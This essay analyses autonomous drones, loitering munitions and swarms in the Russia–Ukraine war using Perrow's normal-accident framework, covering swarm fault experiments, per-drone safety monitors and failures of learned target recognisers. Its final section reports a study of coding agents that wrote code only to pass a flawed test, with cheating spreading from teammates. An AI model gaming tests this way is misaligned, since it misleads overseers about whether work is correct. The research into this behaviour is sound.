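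In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry published the results of a test of seven newer drone designs. InternetUA's *Дрони з машинним зором* (2026) reports that each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Passing required two hits in three attempts, and six of the seven makers passed. The ministry said that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year and that a person still decided when to use the guidance.

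Bondar (2026) reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia's most common systems work in much the same way. For the Lancet loitering munition, a reconnaissance drone finds possible targets, people at a ground station choose one, and AI can help with the final approach. The maker says Lancets have hit fast-moving sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had probably steered them all the way to the target.

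The Molniya is a much cheaper drone made of foam and plywood. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of its second model in September 2025, compared with some 400 Lancets. An operator locks on to a target, and the drone then follows a moving object that stands out from its background, even if jamming cuts the link. It does not recognise what kind of object this is. An analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment told 24 Канал that Ukrainian drones can also finish an attack after losing contact (*Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*). Because a person has already picked the target, the exposure of all these drones is closer to HARM's than to Harpy's.

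#### Drones that search

A smaller group of Russian weapons appears to search for and choose targets without human involvement. Bondar's main example is the V2U, a drone with a range of 40 to 60 km and a warhead of up to 3 kg. V2Us that Ukrainians recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile phone networks, but those recovered in October and November had no means of communication. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

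She also cites a report from May 2025 that seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. She treats this as evidence that the group chose its own target, but an operator may have intervened, because V2Us recovered a month or two later still had modems. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, published with the Molfar Intelligence Institute in November 2026, cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets.

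The best-documented case is a strike on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone had a camera but no antenna and flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. Investigators believe an operator programmed it to fly to the petrol station and pick its final target there. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone's developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. This account depends heavily on Ukrainian officials and experts. The New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones from the attack, each of which contained a small Nvidia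 computer.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) uses "fully autonomous" in a way that fits Scharre's definition, since nobody could have called the drone off. Its search area was apparently one petrol station, so the false-match formula would give it a very low exposure. It still killed three people, a risk the formula misses because it leaves out bystanders and failures of flight. The strike is also weak evidence about system accidents, because flying into an obstacle looks like a component failure, and an attack on a petrol station endangers civilians even when the drone hits the tanks. The case does show how adjustable these weapons are, since Russia now uses Molniyas both with and without an operator who picks the target.

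#### Ukraine's own tests

There is less evidence for Ukrainian drones that choose targets. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) relays a New Scientist article about an experiment near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The drones lost contact with their operators when they entered a set area, then searched and attacked by themselves. People later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. The area's boundary was a limit of the kind described above, but nobody was watching, so the wreckage is poor evidence of how often the drones attacked something else.

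The claim comes from a drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The journal also notes that Ukraine officially fields no such weapons and prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That prohibition is hard to reconcile with the ministry's September test of AI guidance in that stage, unless it applies only to choosing the target. In October 2026 officials still said that people decide on lethal force, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom*. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing AI that selects targets in Crimea, as Meduza reports.

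Area limits are also used outside the war. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and hit a target using a map a person had drawn.

### A lone munition and a salvo

For the placements below, the system consists of the munition or munitions, the crew, the target file, any data links and the objects in the search area. The salvo is six munitions that are in the air together and pass target reports to one another.

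| System and operating state | Interactions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| One munition, small area, crew can recall it | Mostly linear | Loose until the dive |
| One munition, wide area, no recall | Linear to near the middle | Tight |
| Salvo sharing data, crew approve each attack | Complex | Near the middle |
| Salvo sharing data, no approval or recall | Complex | Tight |

The munition in the second row can circle for two hours, but it is still tightly coupled if the crew cannot reach it, because nobody can use that time to intervene. Its complexity depends on what is in the area it searches. A wide search over empty desert or open sea adds little that could interact, but one near a front line may take in friendly units that move without telling the crew.

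The salvo is complex even if its members don't coordinate their movements as a swarm would. The six munitions share a target file and software, one false report can reach all of them, and smoke from one strike can change what the next munition detects. As in a mass missile attack, making several decisions at once leaves less time for each, so even an approved salvo is at best in the middle of the coupling scale. A V2U group without modems would belong in the last row if its members exchange information. Bondar infers that they do from painted markings on their wings, but cannot confirm it.

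Sharing data has an uncertain effect on exposure. If six munitions divide the 500 square km between them, the expected number of false matches is still 0.5, but the search takes 25 minutes instead of two and a half hours. If each searches a separate 500 square km, the expected number rises to 3, and at least one false match is almost certain. A second munition could also check each match before the first one dives. If its errors were independent of the first's, the expected number of false matches in the shared area would fall from 0.5 to 0.025. But a second munition with the same software and a similar view of the object would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, so the real figure would lie between 0.025 and 0.5.

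## Where do drone swarms fall?

The six loitering munitions in the salvo shared target reports but did not coordinate their movements. Drones in a swarm also adjust their flight and tasks to one another, so a fault in one can change where the others go even if the faulty drone never reports a target. But people call almost any large group of drones a swarm, and these groups fall in different parts of Perrow's chart.

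### Mass, formation or swarm

If 100 pilots each steer one drone, the group is a mass. The drones have no connection with one another, and the pilots coordinate by talking, if at all. In a centrally coordinated formation, one computer calculates a path for every drone and loads it before take-off or transmits it during the flight. In a swarm in the strict sense, each drone senses some of the others, or exchanges data with them, and works out its own next move without a central planner.

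In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) observe that most "swarms" at public shows and military demonstrations are remotely controlled or follow a programmed route. They describe four command structures. One controller can direct every drone, or a hierarchy of controllers can each direct a subgroup. Without a central planner, the drones can agree on a plan by voting or bidding for tasks, or coordination can emerge as each drone reacts to the others. Kayser and Pletsch call all four swarms. On Perrow's chart, it makes more sense to treat the first as a formation, because everything depends on one controller, and to reserve "swarm" for the two structures without a central planner. A hierarchy falls somewhere between a formation and a swarm.

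Armed forces want swarms because they expect coordination to matter more than numbers. Klare's *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?* quotes a 2014 report in which Scharre predicted that vehicles able to coordinate their attack could be far more effective than "uncoordinated systems operating en masse".

### How local rules produce group behaviour

Many swarms fly by three simple rules. Each drone turns to match its neighbours' heading (align), moves closer if they are far away (attract) and moves apart if they are too close (avoid). Suppose a drone at the edge of the group swerves left around a tree. Its nearest neighbours align with it, their neighbours align with them, and soon the whole group has turned left. Most drones never detected the tree, and nobody gave an order to turn. Engineers call this emergent behaviour, a pattern that comes from the drones' interactions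 and is not written in any one drone's program.

Someone can therefore read every rule and still not know what the group will do. In *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, the media scholar Hälterlein (2025) notes that even in a simulation, the same scenario can end very differently depending on the swarm's initial state. He also quotes the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, as saying it would be difficult to predict whether a swarm's adaptive responses would help or harm a mission. If a computer has learned the controller from data, people may not even be able to read its rules.

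A swarm has feedback loops by design. When one drone moves towards another, the second reacts, and its reaction changes what the first does next. Perrow counts feedback loops and limited understanding of how the system works as marks of complexity, and a swarm has both even when every drone works perfectly.

### How many links?

A group of n drones has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 100 drones have 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs. If each drone exchanges data with only six neighbours, there are 100 × 6/2 = 300 links, because each link joins two drones. A formation with one controller needs 100 links, one for each drone.

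| Drones | All possible pairs | Six neighbours each | One central controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 30 | 10 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 300 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

If each drone links to a fixed number of neighbours, the number of links grows in proportion to the size of the swarm. Winfield and Nembrini (2005) make this point in *Safety in Numbers* about their own radio-linked robots, which broadcast only to others within range. Limiting links this way makes large swarms practical, but drones at opposite ends can still affect each other through the drones between them.

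This indirect route can be fast. If 100 drones fly in a flat honeycomb pattern, each linked to the six around it, a wrong position report from the middle reaches six drones after one update, 18 after two, 36 after three and the whole swarm after six. At two updates a second, that takes three seconds, or about twice as long if the error starts at the edge. This assumes that every drone accepts the error and passes it on, which good software might prevent.

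### Replaceable drones and shared errors

Swarms look loosely coupled because no single member is essential. In 2016 the US Department of Defense released 103 small Perdix drones in a test. A few appeared to crash, but the department, quoted by Hälterlein, said the others could rearrange themselves to maintain coverage. A swarm without a central controller also has no headquarters for a fault or an enemy to disable. It therefore seems to have spare equipment and more than one way to reach its goal.

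The argument for tight coupling is that errors can spread through a swarm. Kayser and Pletsch warn that one drone's malfunction could cascade, altering the behaviour of other drones or the whole swarm. Spare drones are little help, since they receive the same wrong data and usually run the same software. Klare goes further and imagines swarms that keep fighting despite an instruction to return home, but he offers no evidence that any swarm has done this. He also quotes a better-founded warning from a US commission on AI, which in 2021 expected risks from "challenging and untested complexities of interaction" between autonomous weapons.

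Both arguments can be right because they concern different failures. Experiments with unarmed robots give some idea of how far each one holds.

### Ten drones near Bordeaux

*Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues, 2025) describes an outdoor test of a flock of ten 500-gram quadcopters. The drones flew in April 2025 within a circle 50 metres across, in winds of about 20 km/h with stronger gusts. Each drone reacted only to the two neighbours that influenced it most. The researchers fixed attraction strength at 0.5 and varied alignment strength between 0.025 and 0.4. Attraction turned into repulsion when two drones came closer than about 6.5 metres.

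To measure order, they drew an arrow of length one for each drone's heading, added the arrows together and divided the length of the result by the number of drones. This measure, called polarisation, is 1 if all ten drones fly the same way. If nine fly north and one flies south, it is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Ten random headings give about 0.28 on average.

The drones stayed together but pointed in different directions at low alignment settings, and flew as one aligned group at high settings. Polarisation fluctuated most at settings between 0.1 and 0.2, where small disturbances had large effects. Raising the setting from 0.075 to 0.4 aligned the group in about five seconds, and lowering it back to 0.075 undid the alignment in about 15 seconds.

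The researchers then sent an eleventh drone towards the centre of the flock. With alignment just above the sensitive range, the flock turned sharply, lost much of its order and recovered within five or six seconds. With strong alignment, it kept its order while avoiding the intruder. In simulations, flocks in the sensitive range also recovered faster than strongly aligned ones. Verdoucq and colleagues see this as a reason to operate near that range when a threat is likely, but warn that the same sensitivity leaves a swarm more vulnerable to measurement errors.

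The flock's motion was tightly coupled in one respect, because a disturbance could affect the whole group in seconds, before a supervisor could have understood it. Yet the flock also absorbed the disturbance without help, as a loosely coupled system does. For armed drones, the difference between flying and firing would matter a great deal, because a flock that can recover its formation in five seconds still cannot take back a weapon that one of its drones released in the meantime.

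The experiment is also good evidence of complexity. The simulations placed the sensitive range at 0.05 to 0.075, well below the range observed outdoors. The researchers attribute the gap mostly to their simplified model of how the drones fly. In the simulations, doubling the flock to 20 drones roughly doubled the alignment strength needed to produce the same order. An operator who added drones without changing any rule could therefore accidentally move a swarm from one state to another.

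The flock was less decentralised than its rules suggest. Each drone had its own control program, but a ground station collected all the positions once a second and relayed the commands. A fault there could have affected all ten drones. The flights show how local rules behave in wind and with delays, but they provide little evidence about how a swarm copes without a central station. The data was also limited, with some scenarios flown only a few times.

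### Robots that half fail

A drone that partly fails may be a bigger problem for a swarm than one that fails completely. Winfield and Nembrini examined a group of wheeled robots that had to stay together, move to a beacon and surround it. They considered 30 combinations of six kinds of fault and five group behaviours. Fifteen had no effect on the group, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious effect.

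A robot that lost all power was the least harmful, because the others steered around it. The most harmful was one whose motors had failed while its radio still worked. Its neighbours continued to treat it as a member and stayed close to it, which held the group back.

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested this with ten small robots that used infrared light to stay together while moving to a beacon. They caused faults on purpose and measured how long the others took to get away from the failed robots. Each row gives the average of ten runs, except the last, where the swarm reached the beacon in only six:

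| Fault | Seconds to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass a robot that causes no delay) | 328 |
| One robot dead | 387 |
| Two robots dead | 453 |
| One robot with failed motors, still signalling | 879 |
| Two robots with failed motors, still signalling | 1,279 |

Even in the six successful runs with two half-working robots, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with them.

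Bjerknes and Winfield then estimated what would happen in larger swarms. A larger swarm of this type moves more slowly and has to travel further to get all its members clear of a failed robot, so the escape time grows in proportion to the number of robots, at about 88 seconds per robot. They assumed that each robot fails once every eight hours on average, always in the worst way, and that a swarm can cope as long as no more than a tenth of its members have failed.

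Ten robots need about 15 minutes to escape. On average 0.3 of them fail in that time, and the swarm can tolerate one failure. Forty robots need 59 minutes, during which about 4.6 fail, but the swarm can tolerate only four failures. In the model, the larger swarm is 50 per cent reliable. Adding robots made this swarm less reliable, contrary to the usual argument for redundancy. If each robot failed only once in 24 hours, the largest swarm with 90 per cent reliability would have 70 robots instead of 20.

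The exact figures depend on one task and on trials with only ten robots. The finding applies best to swarms whose members must stay together or combine their efforts, because drones that search separate areas do not hold one another back in this way.

Newer experiments look more encouraging at first. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), robots formed a temporary hierarchy, replaced a failed leader and reorganised after losing up to two-thirds of the group. They also recovered when the whole group temporarily lost communication or vision, which is a useful test of a common-mode failure. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), when some robots were lost, the others took over their search, relay and response tasks.

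But the first study shut its failed robots down, and the second treated them as absent. Both therefore support the older finding that a swarm copes well with robots that stop working completely, but neither tests a robot that keeps sending misleading signals. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), which covers partial failure, accepts that half-working robots can seriously degrade a swarm. It finds that dealing with gradual faults early generally works at least as well as waiting for a robot to fail.

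Winfield and Nembrini class a robot that loses communication and wanders off as a minor fault, since the others can finish the task without it. An armed drone that did the same could be the most dangerous member of the swarm. Wood and colleagues call the behaviour of armed drones that lose contact with their swarm a core concern. Winfield and Nembrini also analysed random faults in individual robots but not design errors, such as a software mistake that all the members share.

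### A safety monitor for each drone

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, August 2026) presents a design meant to contain single failures in search-and-rescue swarms. It borrows its targets from civil aviation. An uncontrolled crash of one drone should happen less than once in ten million flight hours. A collision of several drones, or a hostile takeover of the swarm, should happen at most once in a billion hours. A lost control link may occur up to once in 100,000 hours.

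The design treats the swarm software as untrusted. A separate monitor on each drone, with its own hardware, checks navigation, propulsion and communication, and can overrule the swarm software if a command would be unsafe. It also reports each drone's condition to the others. In the worked example, a motor loses 40 per cent of its thrust:

- Within 50 milliseconds, the monitor detects the fault.
- Within 100 milliseconds, it limits the drone's speed and changes how the remaining motors share the load.
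- Within 200 milliseconds, the other drones know about the fault.
- Within 500 milliseconds, they work out that the damaged drone can no longer hold its search path.
- After that, they change course to cover its area, and the damaged drone becomes a radio relay.

This is a direct answer to the problem of the anchored robots, because the neighbours stop relying on a damaged drone as if it were healthy. The monitor has to be very good, however. Giacomossi and colleagues assume that a flight computer fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor's own hardware fails undetected once in 100 million. If C is the share of dangerous faults that the monitor catches, the crash target requires:

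10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷

C must therefore be above 0.9991, which means the monitor must miss fewer than nine faults in 10,000. Nobody has shown that a real monitor can do this. The design is only a concept and a mathematical model, and it has not been flight-tested. The model also assumes that the monitor and the mission computer fail independently, which might not be true if they share a power supply. The extra hardware limits the design to drones of more than about 10 kg, which excludes the small, cheap ones that armed forces most want to use in large numbers.

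A crash target for each drone also allows more crashes across the swarm as the swarm grows. If 100 drones each meet the limit of one crash in ten million flight hours, the swarm could still average one crash every 100,000 hours it spends in the air. That would be an excellent record for small drones, but it covers only crashes.

The list of hazards has no entry for an attack on the wrong target, since rescue drones do not attack. Adding one would be hard because a monitor can compare a motor's speed with the speed the computer commanded, but it has no equally direct way to measure whether a vehicle is hostile. The drones also share their health reports, so if a monitor wrongly reported a healthy drone as damaged, the others would begin to reorganise around the mistake after about half a second.

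### Military swarms by late 2026

At least 11 states had announced military swarm programmes by 2021, according to Hälterlein, and some US projects aim to control thousands of vehicles at once. There is much less evidence of actual use. Hälterlein reports that Israel used Elbit Systems' Legion-X against Hamas in May 2021 to search for targets and relay information. Kayser and Pletsch wrote in 2023 that an operator still had to approve any attack by Legion-X, although a future version could remove that step.

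Other claims are about what a product can do. The German company Helsing says that its HX-2 attack drones can form swarms, and Germany announced in November 2024 that it would send Ukraine 4,000 of them. The Turkish company STM has shown its Kargu drones in formation and in a simulated swarm attack. Neither case shows that such drones have coordinated an attack in combat, and Hälterlein advises against taking developers' claims at face value. In February 2026, Wood and colleagues still wrote that AI-enabled drone swarms "may not be far over the horizon".

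The Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 sent no radio signals, so they may have been separate autonomous drones with similar instructions. Russia's V2U drones would be closer to a swarm if they followed one another by sight using their wing markings, but nobody has confirmed that they do.

By late 2026, the best-documented military swarms were demonstrations and systems that left attacks to a person. As far as is publicly known, large swarms that find and attack targets by themselves were still mostly an ambition. No accident record exists for them, so placing them on the chart relies on experiments with unarmed robots and reasoning from Perrow's criteria.

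### A placement for each type

The system here is a group of 100 armed drones, the people in charge of them, their software and links, and any friendly forces or civilians in the area. The harm is an attack on the wrong target.

| Type and operating state | Interactions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, each pilot choosing a target | Mostly linear | Loose until the final dive |
| Central formation in transit, operator can pause it | Near the middle | Near the middle |
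| Central formation, all ordered to attack at once | Near the middle | Tight |
| Swarm searching, a person approves each attack | Complex | Near the middle |
| Swarm sharing targets and attacking without approval | Complex | Tight |

Pilots in a mass must infer what is happening from camera images, but one pilot's mistake does not redirect the other 99 drones. This assumes that each pilot has a separate radio channel. If the drones interfere with one another's signals, the mass has a common-mode connection and moves towards the middle of the complexity axis.

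The formation is easier to understand than a swarm because its drones follow a plan that somebody can inspect. Its weakness is the central computer, which can send the same wrong order to every drone. An operator who notices the error while the drones are in transit can pause the group if they can hover or circle safely, but has no chance to do so during a simultaneous attack.

A drone swarm meets all four tests of complexity. Its drones share software and data, react to one another in feedback loops, give their supervisor only an indirect picture and can produce behaviour that nobody can explain at the time. The swarm is also tightly coupled when the harm considered is a mistaken attack, because other drones cannot correct the mistake, and if they all accept the same false target, the spare drones add to the damage. Its coupling would be loose if the harm were a failed mission, since other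 drones can take over from lost ones.

Human approval loosens the coupling only while people can keep up. Someone who needs ten seconds to judge a target would take almost 17 minutes to approve 100 attacks one by one. A commander who wants the drones to strike together would have to add people or let one person approve targets in batches, and batch approval moves the swarm back towards tight coupling.

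## What does machine learning add to interactive complexity?

The three rules of a flocking swarm are short enough to read, even if nobody can foresee exactly how the drones will behave. People also wrote Patriot's longer criteria for recognising a missile, so a British inquiry into the Tornado accident could examine them and explain why they were too broad. Many newer weapons rely on machine learning instead. A computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until a program gives the right answer for most of its training examples, and the finished weights contain no written rule that an inquiry could read.

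### From written rules to fitted behaviour

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides automatic target recognition into two stages. Software detects a possible target in an image, then classifies it. To train a classifier, developers feed it labelled images. For each image the program gives every class a score, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the correct class will score higher next time. In use, the program picks the class with the highest score. If it has ten classes of vehicle and no "unknown" option, it will assign an eleventh kind of vehicle to one of those ten.

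Developers can use trial and error in a simulator to train a controller, the program that steers a drone or chooses its next move. The controller tries an action, a scoring rule rates the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely.

Three properties of learned software correspond to items on Perrow's list:

| Property | Mark of complexity | Effect in a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Training fits its behaviour to examples | Limited understanding | Nobody can list everything it will accept as a target |
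| People cannot easily inspect the reasons for an output | Indirect information | The crew see a label and have to guess what produced it |
| One change in the surroundings can alter many outputs | Common-mode connections | The same snow can mislead every drone that runs the software |

Written software as long as Patriot's can also be hard to understand, but engineers can trace a fault to particular lines of code. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 US soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts that investigators traced the failure to a timing error that built up when the computer ran for too long, and that specialists had already written a patch. Developers can't fix a learned recogniser by patching a single faulty line. They can retrain it with more examples, but this changes weights that it also uses to recognise other classes, so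 it may start making errors on inputs it used to classify correctly.

Two drones that run the same weights have a common-mode connection even if they never exchange a signal. This connection is easy to miss because it doesn't appear on a wiring diagram. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) point out in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that there is often only one "best" model for a set of data, which makes that model a single point of failure. Developers also adapt large public models to new purposes by retraining a small part of them, which probably leaves most of the original weaknesses in place. Weapons from two manufacturers could therefore share a flaw that neither company knows about.

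Controllers that adjust themselves can hide a fault for a long time. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a problem called bursting, which engineers encountered in the 1970s and 1980s. During a long stable period, the controller received too little variation to estimate its settings properly, so they drifted. It then began to oscillate, which supplied enough information to correct the settings, and returned to normal. A controller with frozen weights cannot drift this way, but it can encounter situations that its simulator never produced.

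### When the surroundings change

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on changed conditions. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images of the ground through cloud and darkness. Shaya used a standard set of radar images of ten military vehicles, on which a modern network scores 99 per cent. He blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. A network trained and tested on those frames still named the missing vehicle correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

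Shaya then used a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle. He trained the network on images from two simple landscapes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. Random guessing would be correct 2.5 per cent of the time.

| Input to the network | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
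| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In new scenes, the network did better without the background, so the background was causing errors. Training had connected the ground to the label, which no designer had planned.

Another of Shaya's experiments varied the radar's downward angle. The network was trained on images of 30 vehicles at the test angle, but on images of the other ten only at an angle 45 degrees away. It recognised those ten correctly 9 per cent of the time and classified almost 90 per cent of their images as one of the 30. When it was trained without images of any vehicle at the test angle, it recognised the ten correctly 22 per cent of the time. Adding information about some vehicles had made others harder to recognise, apparently because the network had learned to treat the appearance of the test angle as a sign that the vehicle was one of the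 30.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a well-prepared army, which would train on more than two landscapes. The network also could not output "unknown", so its definite but wrong labels were partly a result of the design. However, a larger model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images still scored only 17 per cent in the new scenes.

Weather affects cameras more than it affects radar. *YOLOatr* (2025) notes that extreme weather and temperatures reduce the heat contrast between a target and its background, which thermal cameras rely on. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) found that a detector performed significantly worse on satellite images of tiny ships, which look very different from the usual test images. In tests of Project Maven, a US military programme that uses AI to find targets in images, the software correctly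 identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for soldiers. In snow, the software's accuracy fell to about 30 per cent. It has probably improved since then.

People may not notice such a drop. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a US program whose real success rate was about 25 per cent. It also explains that good training data is scarce for armed forces because photographs of Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missiles are much harder to get than photographs of pedestrians.

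### From a wet field to a clean symbol

A poor recogniser need not cause a bad attack, because other software and people handle its output first, but they can also make its errors harder to see. In a hypothetical case, a drone searches for missile launchers and sends its results to a ground station. Its developers tested it in dry weather, but it is now raining, and a lorry is standing in a wet field.

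| Stage | Input | Output | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | Five images of the lorry | "Launcher" three times, with low scores, and nothing twice | The rain has changed the background |
| Tracker | Three detections and two gaps | One continuous track labelled "launcher" | The gaps and the low scores |
| Planner | A confirmed track | A proposed attack | All the evidence came from one camera |
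| Display | The track and the proposal | One red symbol | Everything except position and label |

The tracker fills gaps between detections because a vehicle that disappears behind a tree for a second is still there. It predicts the vehicle's position from its last known speed and joins later detections to the same track.

Suppose the tracker confirms a label when at least three images out of five agree, and the recogniser mistakes a lorry for a launcher in 5 per cent of images in dry weather. If the errors are independent, in rain as well as in dry weather, the chance of a false confirmation is about 0.1 per cent. If rain raises the recogniser's error rate to 40 per cent, that chance rises to 32 per cent. An eightfold increase in the recogniser's error rate therefore makes a false confirmation by the tracker about 270 times as likely.

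But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because all five images show the same lorry on the same wet ground. In the extreme case, where the recogniser gets all five right or all five wrong, the rule gives no protection, and the chance of a false confirmation is 5 per cent in dry weather and 40 per cent in rain.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method for finding such problems during design. At each point where a machine and a person exchange information, an analyst asks how the output handles uncertainty and how much it changes when the input changes slightly, then traces each possible failure upstream and downstream. Several unstable stages in a row can amplify a fault, while a stage whose output barely changes in response to small input changes can damp it. The paper illustrates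 the method with an invented air traffic control assistant and does not show that it prevents accidents.

Damping can also hide signs of an error. In June 1980, officers recognised the false missile warnings partly because the numbers on their screens kept jumping. When a tracker steadies a flickering label, the operator no longer sees that kind of evidence.

The chain looks linear in a table because each stage passes its result to the next, but other connections make it complex. Suppose a careful operator sends another drone to check. That drone runs the same recogniser on images of the same wet field and also reports a launcher. The display shows two sources in agreement, and the operator has no sign that the rain caused both reports.

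### The case for normal AI accidents

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argues that many AI systems meet all of Perrow's conditions. People cannot fully understand or test them, they act too fast for anyone to stop an error, and adding safety software introduces more parts that can fail. Competition makes this worse because it rewards speed and early deployment. Maas allows exceptions where slow human institutions act on the output, as courts do with sentencing software, or where everyone involved wants the system to be safe, but he thinks neither holds on a battlefield. He finds it plausible that many AI applications are even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power.

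Part of this argument is double counting. Maas says AI systems suffer from common-mode failures because it can be unclear whether an error came from a sensor, the training data or an attack. That is a problem of indirect information, not of a shared part. His point about near misses is stronger. NORAD could learn from its false alarms because it knew they had happened. When a recogniser nearly chooses the wrong label, there may be no sign of it.

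Williams and Yampolskiy turned Perrow's chart into a form that an analyst can fill in. The analyst rates complexity and coupling around the AI component and reads off a risk of system accident, from low to catastrophic. The analyst also rates how much time people have, what they can observe and how easily they can correct a fault, and fills in the form again for each thing the AI can affect. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, gets a medium risk for its movements around the home and a low one for the cleanliness of the floor. Williams and Yampolskiy put the worst damage from its movements at a few hundred dollars, but their footnote describes an incident that required paramedics, in which a similar robot got tangled in a sleeping person's hair.

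Unlike Maas, they think autonomous weapons increase the danger of normal accidents mainly because the potential harm is so much greater, not because the technology brings new kinds of failure. A system's position on the chart doesn't depend on how much harm it could do, as the comparison between HARM and Harpy showed.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) classed the AI of their day as complex but loosely coupled, and expected future AI to be both complex and tightly coupled. They give machine translation as an example of growing complexity. Older programs worked in separate steps, and developers could check the result of each step before the next began. A single network now does the whole job, so developers can no longer make those checks. The authors considered current AI loosely coupled because few systems connected one model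 to another. That is no longer true in late 2026, when teams of AI agents are common. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, puts AI next to nuclear power plants on the chart.

These placements conflict mainly because "AI" covers many systems rather than one with a defined boundary. Sentencing software in a slow court and a recogniser connected to a missile launcher may use similar methods but belong in different quadrants.

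### Opacity and interaction

A part of a system can be hard to understand without affecting other parts unexpectedly. Suppose a recogniser marks possible launchers in photographs and an analyst has a day to check each mark. Nobody may know why it marked a barn, but the analyst can see the barn and delete the mark. The system is linear and loosely coupled despite its opaque component. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that applying Perrow to an AI deployment "requires an account of the relevant interactions". Bianchi and colleagues mention the 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3 as a sign of complexity, but a parameter count doesn't describe those interactions.

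Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reply in *Unsafe at any AUC* that treating a large model as one component only seems to reduce the number of interactions, because the model combines many components, inputs and human decisions. Shaya's results support them. The ground, the viewing angle and the choice of other vehicles in the training set all affected the label in ways nobody had planned. But these hidden interactions matter to the wider system only if the wrong label is passed on, which happens when a planner accepts every confirmed track but not when an analyst has a day to check it.

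Machine learning can also remove failures. A recogniser that reliably told a Tornado from an anti-radiation missile would have stopped the 2003 chain of events at its first step. Better sensors can help in the same way. *AVID* (2026) compares how well visible-light and infrared images separate birds from drones, using an estimated upper bound on the error rate. With clean images, the bound was 0.148 for visible light and 0.162 for infrared. Averaged over seven severe simulated disturbances, it rose to 0.280 for visible light but only to 0.214 for infrared. An infrared camera would therefore help in many bad conditions, though visible light still did slightly better under one kind of blur.

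A second sensor also needs software to merge its data with the first's, which adds a connection. Adding the sensor is probably still worthwhile if the two fail in different conditions. But Kroll and colleagues are right that a component's test score cannot establish that a system is safe.

### Learned agents that copy one another

The best evidence that learned programs can interact in unplanned ways comes from software agents that write code. Unlike weapons, these agents had no sensors or physical controls. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Each agent received a programming task in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass that test, but they could report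 the problem instead.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI review, which nearly always rejected it | 34% |

Most of this behaviour came from the connection between the agents, whose weights stayed the same throughout, so a test of one agent alone would have missed it. A harmless-looking sentence also had a large effect. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do it. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated.

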